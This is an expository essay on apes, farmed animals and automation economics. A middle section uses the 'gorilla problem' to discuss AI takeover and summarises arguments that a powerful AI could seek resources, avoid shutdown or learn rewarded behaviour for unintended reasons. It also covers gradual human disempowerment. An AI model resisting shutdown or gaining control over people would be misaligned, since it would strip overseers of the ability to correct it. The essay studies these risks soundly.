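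Much of the harm from logging has come from its roads, which hunters use to reach the animals and send meat to the towns. Large parts of central Africa had no roads until the mid-1990s. Since then, almost all the unprotected dry-ground forest in the central chimpanzee's range has become logging concessions. Strindberg and colleagues estimated that where there were no guards, gorilla nests were 55 per cent denser 25 kilometres from a road than half a kilometre from one. West Africa had lost more than 80 per cent of its original forest by the early 2000s as people turned it into farmland.

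Disease has been the other major cause of death. Ebola, which infects apes as well as people, has killed 90 to 95 per cent of the apes in the worst-hit areas. Chimpanzee populations recover slowly because a female usually has her first infant at 13 or 14 and the next about five to seven years later.

Hardly any of the people who harmed chimpanzees and gorillas wanted there to be fewer of them. Loggers wanted timber, farmers wanted fields, and a hunter who set a snare for an antelope gained nothing when a gorilla lost a hand in it. Some of the harm was deliberate, as when people shot chimpanzees for meat or took their infants. Animals can therefore suffer because people have no reason to consider them or because people have found a use for them.

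### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

American scientists also used chimpanzees as stand-ins for people in medical research because the two species are so similar. The psychologist Robert Yerkes opened a chimpanzee research station in Florida in 1930, and in January 1961 NASA sent a chimpanzee called Ham into space before risking an astronaut. Researchers infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and, in the 1980s, with HIV. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began a breeding programme to supply AIDS research. But infected chimpanzees rarely fell ill, which made them a poor model of AIDS, and in 1995 NIH stopped breeding them because it had more than it needed.

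Congress created a sanctuary system for retired research chimpanzees in 2000. In 2011, when American laboratories still had more than 900 chimpanzees, a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that most of the research on them was unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided in 2013 to retire all but 50 of its chimpanzees. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, so scientists needed a permit for invasive experiments. That November, NIH decided to retire the remaining 50.

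Campaigners had opposed these experiments on moral grounds for decades. They won once scientists could do most of the work with cell cultures, other animals and human volunteers, so that ending the experiments did little harm to medicine. The committee could not agree on whether chimpanzees were still necessary for developing a hepatitis C vaccine, one of the few cases where giving them up might have held back medicine significantly. Human sympathy helped the chimpanzees, but it might not have been enough if the research had still been saving many lives.

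### How mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas owe their recovery to unusually intensive human care. The Virunga parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Gorilla groups that were "habituated", or used to people, also had guards with them all day and vets who treated life-threatening injuries and illnesses.

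Robbins and colleagues used this difference to measure the effect of the extra care. Between 1967 and 2008 the habituated groups grew by 4.1 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years, while the unhabituated groups shrank by 0.7 per cent a year. Veterinary care could account for up to 40 per cent of the difference in growth. Vets treated 42 gorillas for snare wounds, and all but one survived. The researchers attribute most of the rest to protection from poachers. The study was not a randomised experiment, but differences in food supply and group size did not explain the result.

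Gorillas had something to offer in return, because people like looking at them. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. In Uganda, nearby villages get a share of the money from gorilla tourism, which gives residents a reason to tolerate the animals. But gorillas cannot bargain over the price or withhold access, and if tourists lost interest, the gorillas could do nothing to win them back.

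Human attitudes also help apes that few tourists visit. Along part of the Gabonese coast, local custom forbids eating chimpanzees. Strindberg and colleagues' model predicts 88 per cent more chimpanzee nests there than in a similar area where people eat chimpanzees. But people have protected only some apes, and more than three-quarters of the range of western lowland gorillas and central chimpanzees has no guards.

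Senckenberg warns that mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains if protection stopped. Residents near Uganda's Bwindi park told ABC News that the gorillas' forest is not growing with their population (*Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out*, 2026). The residents now plant trees outside the park so that they have less reason to cut any inside it.

### The gorilla problem

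The computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that people's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Their shared argument has four premises:

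1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent, since gorillas are far stronger.
2. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than any human.
3. Such machines could gain as much control over people as people have over gorillas.
4. Nothing guarantees that machines in control would want what is good for people.

If all four hold, people's future would depend on the machines' goals. Bostrom and Russell both think machines could harm people without hating them. Bostrom argues that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Russell worries about machines that faithfully pursue an objective when their designers have left something important out of it. In central Africa, logging and snares have done great harm to chimpanzees and gorillas, although the people responsible had aims unrelated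 to the apes.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Humans were already more intelligent than gorillas 50,000 years ago, but they did gorillas little harm then. The catastrophic losses came much later, after people had guns, roads and billions of customers. Humans gained control through accumulated knowledge combined with large numbers, both of which intelligence helped to produce. AI systems would not need thousands of years to gain the same advantages, because they learn from human knowledge during training and their owners can make as many copies as their computers can run.

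### Whether people have better protection than gorillas

People can choose whether and how to build AI, a choice gorillas never had about humans. Bostrom accepts the difference: "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." Designers can also train a machine to be helpful, while gorillas had no influence over what humans came to value. This is probably the best reason to expect people to fare better than the apes did. It directly counters the fourth premise, because machines might care about people if their makers succeed in training them to.

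Success is far from certain, however, because developers reward behaviour they like, and a system could learn to produce that behaviour for reasons they did not intend. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who had many children, yet people with the same instincts now use contraception. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. The gorilla problem may therefore be solvable, but his proposal helps only if it works and the companies that build the most powerful systems adopt something like it.

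People can also write laws and contracts. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that whether machines share human values matters less than whether they obey the same laws as humans. Machines would need property rights and enforceable contracts to deal with one another, and might not want to weaken these by robbing humans. But powerful groups have often kept contracts among their own members while breaking agreements with weaker groups. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and violated many of them.

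Legal protection for apes depends heavily on enforcement. The same laws protect gorillas throughout the forests that Strindberg and colleagues surveyed. Yet in their model, gorilla density is 52 per cent lower in an unguarded area far from any road than in a guarded area beside one. Unlike gorillas, people can hire their own guards, lawyers and soldiers, but that protection would weaken if machines took over those jobs and nobody could check whom they served.

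The ability to choose is also less useful when the choice is divided among thousands of competing people. A company might prefer to develop AI slowly but fear that a rival won't, and a government might fear the same of another country. Each could make a sensible decision and still contribute to a result none of them wanted.

### How people could become unneeded without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe such a result in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which no machine has to seize power or even want it. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because they depend on people and tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. If AI made them less dependent on people, voting and other deliberate forms of influence might turn out to be weaker than they seemed.

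In the economy, the process starts with ordinary business decisions. Employers of human workers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, but few of these requirements apply to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer skilled workers and makes employers rely on AI even more. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If people had less to spend, businesses would respond less to what people want.

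Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people would remain prosperous through investments or public payments but steer a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs. They might not see this coming during relative disempowerment, because growth and even wages could look healthy for years.

Governments depend on people for more than taxes. Rulers have to avoid mistreating the families from which they recruit soldiers and police, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces and mass surveillance would remove both limits on rulers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft and interpret more of the law, perhaps until people need AI to understand it. As a historical example, they cite South Korea and Taiwan, which educated their populations under authoritarian rule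 because they needed skilled workers, and later became democracies.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed human followers to survive, so those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and spread them among themselves, an idea could thrive without benefiting people. The paper gives a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of text can now lead other companies' models to behave similarly. This has done little harm so far. The cultural argument is the most speculative part of their case, partly because people still choose most of what they read and watch, and harmful ideologies have killed millions without AI.

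### How trouble in one area spreads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another in harmful ways, as well as keep one another in check as people usually expect. If companies treat workers badly, for instance, voters can elect a government that regulates them. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could likewise use its profits to lobby for looser rules, which would raise its profits further, and people attached to AI companions might oppose restrictions on those companions.

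Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose most people lose their jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but the government no longer depends on its citizens for taxes, and they now depend on it for money. An official could threaten critics' income to silence them, and a strike would no longer cost the government anything. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they can see and hear.

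This is a serious difficulty for solving the problem with redistribution alone, but not a reason to reject redistribution, since people with no income also have little power. It suggests that people would be safer if the payments took the form of assets or legal rights that a government cannot easily take away. But even ownership may not preserve influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues mention researcher Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

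Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, limiting its authority in some areas, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Limiting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, so companies and countries that ignored the limits could gain an advantage.

### Governments that live on oil

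Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce profits and taxes, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or rebelling. AI that can replace workers would remove the first reason, so the powerful would earn more by investing in AI than in schools or healthcare. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals.

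A government that gets its income from oil has less need of educated, healthy taxpayers. Oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway. Company taxes, the closest equivalent to oil revenue for a government funded by AI, made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share starts to approach the figures for oil states.

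Their most useful evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat ruled each throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94 per cent. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, or 59 per cent. Most people there remained in abject poverty while the president's circle took the oil money.

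Oil income alone doesn't explain why the two countries' governments treat their people differently. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers fought an insurgency in Dhofar province until the mid-1970s and had good reason to win people over with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have the same effect on a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, because it could find and crush a rebellion early. They also point out that a ruler who spends on welfare out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

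Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, but where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. However, unmined minerals earn nothing, and the country has been through devastating wars. A government that did not need its citizens is only part of the reason for its poverty.

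Norway is again the main counterexample, with a public oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit its early democracy and the honest bureaucracy it already had when it found oil. They cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. On this evidence, rich democracies have better prospects than the phrase "intelligence curse" suggests. They would still face a much larger change than oil brought to Norway, where most people kept working and paying tax.

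### Criticism of the two arguments

Political scientists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals do not generally make countries less democratic. Many oil states had weak institutions before drilling began, so oil could be blamed for problems it did not cause. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm does appear after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry and began to collect much more of the money. If they are right, it matters a lot who receives the profits from AI. Private companies own the leading AI systems today, so governments might resemble those of countries where a few foreign companies own the wells more than they resemble oil monarchies.

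Oil states also show that people can lose their influence and still live well. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous benefits and very little say in government. Most residents are foreign workers, who do most of the work but receive far less than citizens. What people receive depends more on their legal status than on how useful their labour is, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments look after only the people they need.

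Pensioners in democracies are another difficult case for both works, because they do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners vote, which is one of their own two reasons, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. The second explanation would no longer apply if nobody worked, but the first might. Similarly, the United States ended conscription in 1973 and has since fought its wars with a much smaller, volunteer army, without taking the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. These examples suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for some decades and while most people still work.

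Other critics doubt that people will stop being needed. If Albrecht's 2026 argument about lasting demand for human-made goods is right, companies and governments will keep some reason to invest in people. That would slow the process but might not stop it, since workers who earn 4.5 per cent of all income would have much less bargaining power than workers who earn over half. The intelligence curse also conflicts with Trammell's hope that redistribution will get easier as long as democracy lasts, because Drago and Laine think automation would gradually remove the reasons for democracy to last.

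Kulveit and colleagues also assume that people with capable AI advisers would not see the danger in time or could not act together if they did. But an honest adviser could warn a voter that a new law would weaken elections, and millions of such advisers could help people organise. This could be a powerful defence, and it is close to the AI representatives that Kulveit and colleagues recommend. It would work better if people had such advisers while governments still needed their taxes and employers still needed their work.

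## What human wealth did to farmed animals

Humans have more use for chickens, pigs and fish than ever before. Unlike horses and wild apes, farmed animals multiplied as people became richer and wanted more meat, eggs and milk. Most now live short lives on crowded farms.

### How many animals people farm

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or about eleven for every human, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data. An earlier count, Faunalytics' *Worldwide Animal Slaughter Statistics*, gave 52 billion for 2004, though it covered fewer species. The number killed rose by 1.85 per cent in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population.

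Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the total has risen for 60 years. Chickens account for most of it. The average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022, according to Sentient Media, a news site about farming. The human population also grew, from about 3.1 billion to 8 billion, so total chicken consumption rose roughly fifteenfold. The slaughter figures exclude the male chicks that egg producers kill soon after hatching.

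Governments record farmed fish by weight, so researchers estimate the number of fish from the typical size of each species. Fishcount, a project that makes such estimates, estimates that 130 billion farmed fish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion, and that the number rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. These figures exclude fish that die before harvest.

Between 70 and 72 per cent of farmed fish have no legal protection, according to Compassion in World Farming's *New study shows huge increase in global farmed fish numbers* (2023), and fewer than 1 per cent belong to a species with its own legal rules for slaughter. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or in a slurry of ice without being stunned first.

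### Most of the world's mammals and birds, by weight

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of their members, because a cow needs far more food and land than a mouse. Livestock and pets make up 59 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone account for 38 per cent. These shares come from a 2023 study by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, who updated a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, with similar results.

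The 2018 study is still the source for birds. It estimates that poultry make up 71 per cent of bird biomass, but the weight of wild birds is very uncertain. One method gave 5 million tonnes and another gave 24 million, and the study used the geometric mean, about 11 million. Wild birds make up 14 per cent of the total under the lower estimate and 44 per cent under the higher, so poultry outweigh them either way.

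*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined, so livestock did not yet dominate. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes*. The early figures for wild mammals rest on limited data, but no plausible error would reverse the trend.

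### Breeding a faster chicken

A broiler is a chicken raised for meat. The modern broiler industry began with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a 1945 American contest. Breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

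Better feed and housing could explain some of that change. To isolate the effect of breeding, researchers at the University of Alberta raised three chicken strains on the same modern diet. Scientists had kept two of them without further selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005.

| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Feed per kilogram of weight gained, to 42 days |
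|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg |

At eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 birds. That is an increase of 364 per cent, although later reviews often describe it as more than 400 per cent. The feed figures somewhat exaggerate the gain in efficiency, because the 1957 birds wasted a lot of their food. Breeders could change chickens this quickly because a hen produces about 120 offspring a year, whereas a cow may have one calf.

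Farmers had little choice but to adopt the new birds. Suppose feed costs 40 cents a kilogram and a farmer with the 1978 strain makes 5 cents profit per kilogram of chicken. A neighbour with the 2005 strain spends about 9 cents less on feed per kilogram of chicken. If the neighbour cuts the price by 6 cents, he still makes about 8 cents, but the first farmer loses 1 cent if he matches it. Shoppers got most of the benefit. American poultry prices rose half as fast as other prices between 1960 and 2004, and annual consumption rose from 9.4 kilograms a person in 1950 to 39.2 in 2005.

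Competition also pushed farmers to move animals indoors, where farming takes less land and fewer workers, and the animals use less of their feed to move and keep warm. Green Queen, a food-industry news site, reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any moment, live on factory farms. That implies about 31 billion farmed land animals in total are alive at once. With 83 billion killed in 2022, the average animal lives for four or five months, though a chicken can live for more than five years.

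### Lameness and heart disease

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) assessed how well 51,000 broilers walked, from flocks totalling 4.8 million birds. At an average age of 40 days, and after farmers had culled some of the worst cases, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could barely walk.

A survey like this can't separate the effects of fast growth from those of bad housing, but experiments can. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) describes one that housed several breeds in similar conditions. Between 27 and 39 per cent of birds in the fast-growing breeds were obviously lame, compared with 10 per cent in a breed that gained weight about a quarter more slowly. Weight alone doesn't explain the difference, because in another experiment birds that reached 2.7 kilograms in 54 days walked worse than birds that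 took 81 days to reach the same weight. Birds of a single fast-growing breed also walked better when researchers slowed their growth by feeding them less.

The recent Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* complicates this, because it found leg disorders in more than 10 per cent of the birds that died or that farmers put down, with no significant difference between types of production. But data on dead birds are a poor guide to how well the survivors walked, so the experiments on living birds deserve more weight.

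Fast-growing broilers sit for 70 to 80 per cent of the day, often on damp litter that burns their feet. In one comparison, 67 per cent of modern birds had sore feet at slaughter, against about 0.4 per cent (three of 722) of birds from a 1972 line.

The evidence on hearts is less settled. A bird with more muscle needs more oxygen, and if its lungs can't carry the extra blood, pressure builds up and fluid can collect in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. Studies from about 25 years ago found irregular heartbeats in 17 to 35 per cent of fast-growing broilers, but in fewer than 2 per cent of those on a restricted diet. Riber and Wurtz also cite research that found modern broilers had smaller hearts for their size than the 1957 strain. But dissections in the Alberta trial found no significant difference in heart weight between the 1957 and 2005 birds after adjusting for body size.

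In *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026) warn against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure. Breeders have made ascites much rarer. In one recent comparison, slaughterhouses rejected 0.16 per cent of fast-growing birds for ascites and none of the slower-growing ones.

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for fast growth but must live long enough to breed, so farmers restrict their food, which can leave the birds chronically hungry.

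### Whether richer people eat less meat

World meat consumption per person rose from about 23 kilograms in 1961 to 43 in 2021, with the steepest increases in fast-growing economies such as South Korea and China. Some economists expect consumption to fall once people are rich enough. They call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

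*Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) tests the idea on 79 countries between 1991 and 2018. In simplified form, its model is

protein eaten = a + b × income − c × income².

If b and c are both positive, consumption rises with income at first and peaks when income equals b ÷ 2c. In the study, that peak comes at $43,000 to $45,000 a person. The average income in the data was $16,600, so a typical country would have to become more than two and a half times as rich before consumption started to fall. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the observations lie beyond the peak, so the fall is much less certain than the rise.

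Other estimates differ widely. Kmetkova and Scasny (2022) put the turning point for animal foods at an income of about $81,500, while Ogier-Russell and Holland, in *More money, more meat?*, dispute that meat follows such a curve. A 35-country comparison in The Poultry Site's *Study analyses global meat consumption trends* (2022) found that meat consumption rose with income in emerging economies but was unrelated to income in richer ones. The findings are more consistent for poor and middle-income countries, where most people live.

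Even after a country's meat consumption peaks, the number of animals it farms may keep rising, because people who give up beef often eat chicken instead. Suppose a steer yields 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken 2. Someone who eats 40 kilograms of beef and 20 of chicken a year accounts for about 10.2 animals. If they switch to 20 kilograms of beef and 30 of chicken, they eat 17 per cent less meat but account for about 15.1 animals, almost 50 per cent more. Most of the added animals are broilers, which tend to live in worse conditions than beef cattle.

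Consumers seem to be moving in that direction. *Meat*, a chapter of the OECD's 2026 farming forecast, projects that the world will eat 12 per cent more meat by 2035, including 20 per cent more poultry, which will supply about two-thirds of the extra meat. Heavier birds account for only a tenth of the projected growth in poultry production, so farmers would have to raise roughly 18 per cent more birds.

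If the gains from AI were shared with billions of poorer people, they would probably eat more meat for some time, unless substitutes improved or governments changed how farms treat animals. Kmetkova and Scasny estimate that in low- and middle-income countries, a 1 per cent rise in income increases consumption of animal foods by up to 0.29 per cent. At that upper estimate, doubling someone's income would raise their consumption by about 22 per cent.

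### What wealth can pay for

Richer societies can also afford to treat animals better, and some have started to. The European Union banned bare "battery" cages for laying hens from 2012, though it still allows larger cages with perches and nests. Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens and of pork and veal from very tightly confined animals, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Around 40 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages by 2024, up from less than 10 per cent in 2010.

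Campaigners have also persuaded many food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2024 that companies had met 89 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2023, though this figure relies heavily on what companies disclose. Cage-free hens may still live in packed sheds, but they can walk, spread their wings and usually lay in a nest.

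Such reforms do less for broilers, most of which already live on the floor. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* found that broilers have more leg problems in cages. But uncaged birds still grow too fast for their legs, and helping them would require a different breed.

A slower-growing breed of chicken would not cost shoppers much more. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares a current broiler, which reaches 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days, with one that would take 56 days and need 27 per cent more feed energy. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, so the extra feed would add roughly 18 per cent to that cost. Many households in rich countries could pay this, but most choose the cheaper bird. Shoppers don't see how the chicken lived, and a supermarket that raises its prices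 when others don't risks losing customers.

Slower-growing birds live about 60 per cent longer, so producing the same amount of meat would mean keeping about 60 per cent more birds alive at any time. Switching to them would reduce total suffering only if the improvement in each day of life outweighed the suffering in the extra days.

Farms can also lose some of their progress. Danish organic rules limit how fast broilers may grow, but the limit rose from 35 to 38 grams a day, and farms changed breeds. Riber and Wurtz report that between surveys in 2016–17 and 2022, the share of organic birds that walked completely normally fell to an eighth of its earlier level. The researchers who did the second survey suspected that faster growth was to blame, but walking also deteriorated on conventional farms, so something else may have contributed.

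### What AI could do to farms

Farmers already use AI to watch their animals. The OECD describes systems that combine cameras and sensors to spot unusual behaviour, predict disease and adjust feeding. It expects these to cut costs and help farms cope with labour shortages, though the benefits will depend on equipment prices and farm size. Slaughterhouses use similar technology to grade carcasses and guide cutting robots. In trials on sheep, these robots succeeded in 85 to 92 per cent of attempts.

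Early detection could spare animals a good deal of pain, but only where a farmer has a reason to act on the warning. If treating a lame animal costs $50, a farmer will pay that for a dairy cow worth $2,000, but not for a broiler that will sell for $5 next week. For chickens and fish, AI is likely to help more with problems that affect a whole flock or tank, such as bad air or disease outbreaks. Better disease control might then allow farmers to keep even more animals together.

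Brian Kateman argues in *The real AI nightmare*, a 2024 opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times*, that AI doing exactly what people want would probably run factory farms more efficiently and on a larger scale, leaving fewer workers to notice and report cruelty. Kateman, who co-founded a group that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, names Tyson Foods, CP Foods and the salmon producer Mowi among the companies experimenting with AI. He wants developers to build systems that take the interests of all sentient beings into account.

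AI could instead make farmed animals unnecessary by speeding up research on alternative proteins, such as plant-based substitutes and meat grown from animal cells (cultivated meat). Animal advocates writing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether this would happen. Some think political obstacles could remain even if AI solved the technical problems. Italy and several American states have banned the sale of cultivated meat, and these advocates expect farm lobbies to resist harder as it becomes a serious competitor. Others reply that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would also transform politics. In their view, either AI progress stalls or the world changes so much that factory farming could not survive in its present form.

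The second group is probably right that an upheaval on that scale would change how much power today's lobbies have. Their conclusion about farming is less certain, because rich consumers might pay more for meat from a real animal, just as some people already pay more for a painting because a human made it. Even a market that is small compared with today's could involve billions of animals. Other advocates worry that AI could preserve present attitudes to animals for centuries, or make it profitable to farm new species such as octopuses.

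These forecasts are much more speculative than the OECD's, which looks only ten years ahead and assumes no such change. If cultivated meat became cheaper than chicken, farmers would stop breeding broilers, as they once stopped breeding plough horses. Broiler numbers would fall far faster than horse numbers did, because a broiler lives for only a few weeks.

### Replaceable one by one

Farmers look after animals when it pays. Chicken breeders reduced ascites because a dead or rejected bird earns nothing, and they are now reducing "wooden breast", a muscle disorder that spoils the meat. Kościów and colleagues cite a study in which about two years of further breeding reduced the disorder by 18 per cent and slightly increased breast meat. But a lame broiler that can still reach its food sells for nearly as much as a healthy one, and a breeding hen lays better when she is hungry than when she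 eats freely and grows too heavy.

How much each animal is worth also matters. Farmers were willing to spend dozens of hours a year on each plough horse, because losing one could mean losing a harvest. Nobody could spend even one hour on each broiler and still sell it cheaply. The food industry depends heavily on chickens but can easily replace any one of them.

An AI economy that still had uses for people would therefore give somebody a reason to keep them alive and working, but would not guarantee them a good life. Human workers are in a far stronger position than chickens because they can quit, organise and vote. Those powers would do more for their living conditions than their usefulness would, and people whose work was easy to replace would need those powers most.

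## Wages and ownership in a fully automated economy

A farmer can replace any one broiler chicken for almost nothing, which limits what anyone will spend on it. Once machines can do every job, human pay could also depend on the cost of replacing a worker with a machine. Some of the economists who have worked out what this would mean for wages think the bigger problem would be who owns the machines.

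### Essential and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that, in the long run, people learn how to do every useful kind of work with a finite amount of compute, know-how that Restrepo calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also assumes that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute in the model includes the energy that machines use, so it covers physical work as well as thinking. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic.

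He divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, limits growth. Output cannot keep rising while the amount of this work stays the same, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay the same while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests this kind includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

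Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose food and electricity are both essential, and machines produce only electricity. The power supply could keep doubling, but the number of farmworkers would limit the harvest. Extra power would become less valuable and extra food more valuable, until it became worthwhile to move some machines to farms.

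This is consistent with comparative advantage, even though that principle might seem to require people and machines to specialise in different tasks. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods, and its costs set their prices. The smaller partner still gains from trade, but it has no task to itself.

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up even for the lack of a human touch. An AI therapist, for example, might know each patient perfectly and never tire. In *Discussion*, a published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. They also show that the economy could grow without limit even if Restrepo's assumption is wrong, as long as machines could do enough tasks to sustain growth by themselves.

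### What a replaceable worker earns

If all work is essential, total output in Restrepo's model ends up as

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU × H)

where Σ means adding up over every kind of skill, and

- Y is the economy's total output;
- Q is its total compute;
- A is the output that one unit of compute adds;
- H is the number of people with a given skill;
- CEU, short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill, at whichever of their tasks takes the most compute.

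A worker earns A × CEU, the value of the compute that an employer saves by hiring a person. Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of compute, each adding $10,000 a year to output, along with 60 drivers and 40 nurses. Replacing a driver would take 2 units of compute, and replacing a nurse would take 5, so drivers earn $20,000 and nurses $50,000. Output is $13.2 million, of which workers receive $3.2 million, or 24 per cent. If compute then grows tenfold, output rises to $103.2 million but wages stay the same, so the labour share falls to 3 per cent.

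Before AGI, extra machines made each worker more productive, so pay rose as machines accumulated. In Restrepo's equation for the economy after AGI, the contributions of people and machines are added together, so extra machines do not affect anyone's wage.

People do no better in supplementary work that only humans perform. Hotel staff, for example, might face no competition from machines, but only because their pay is lower than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If their pay rose above that cost, the hotel would automate their work.

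Wages could still grow if AI made all production more efficient, including production by people. This happens in a second version of Restrepo's model, where AI also does scientific research. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his model), his equations imply that output grows by 30 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent. Workers would get richer quickly, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

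### How small the human share could become

In the first version of the model, the labour share can never exceed the human share of compute, which counts each worker as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. For the distant future he gives up to 10^54, citing speculative estimates by Nick Bostrom.

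The table shows the human share for 8 billion people, if replacing each of them takes as much compute as a brain.

| Computers' capacity (operations a second) | Human share if a brain does 10^16 | Human share if a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 10^26 | 44% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10^54 | 8 × 10^-27 % | 8 × 10^-25 % |

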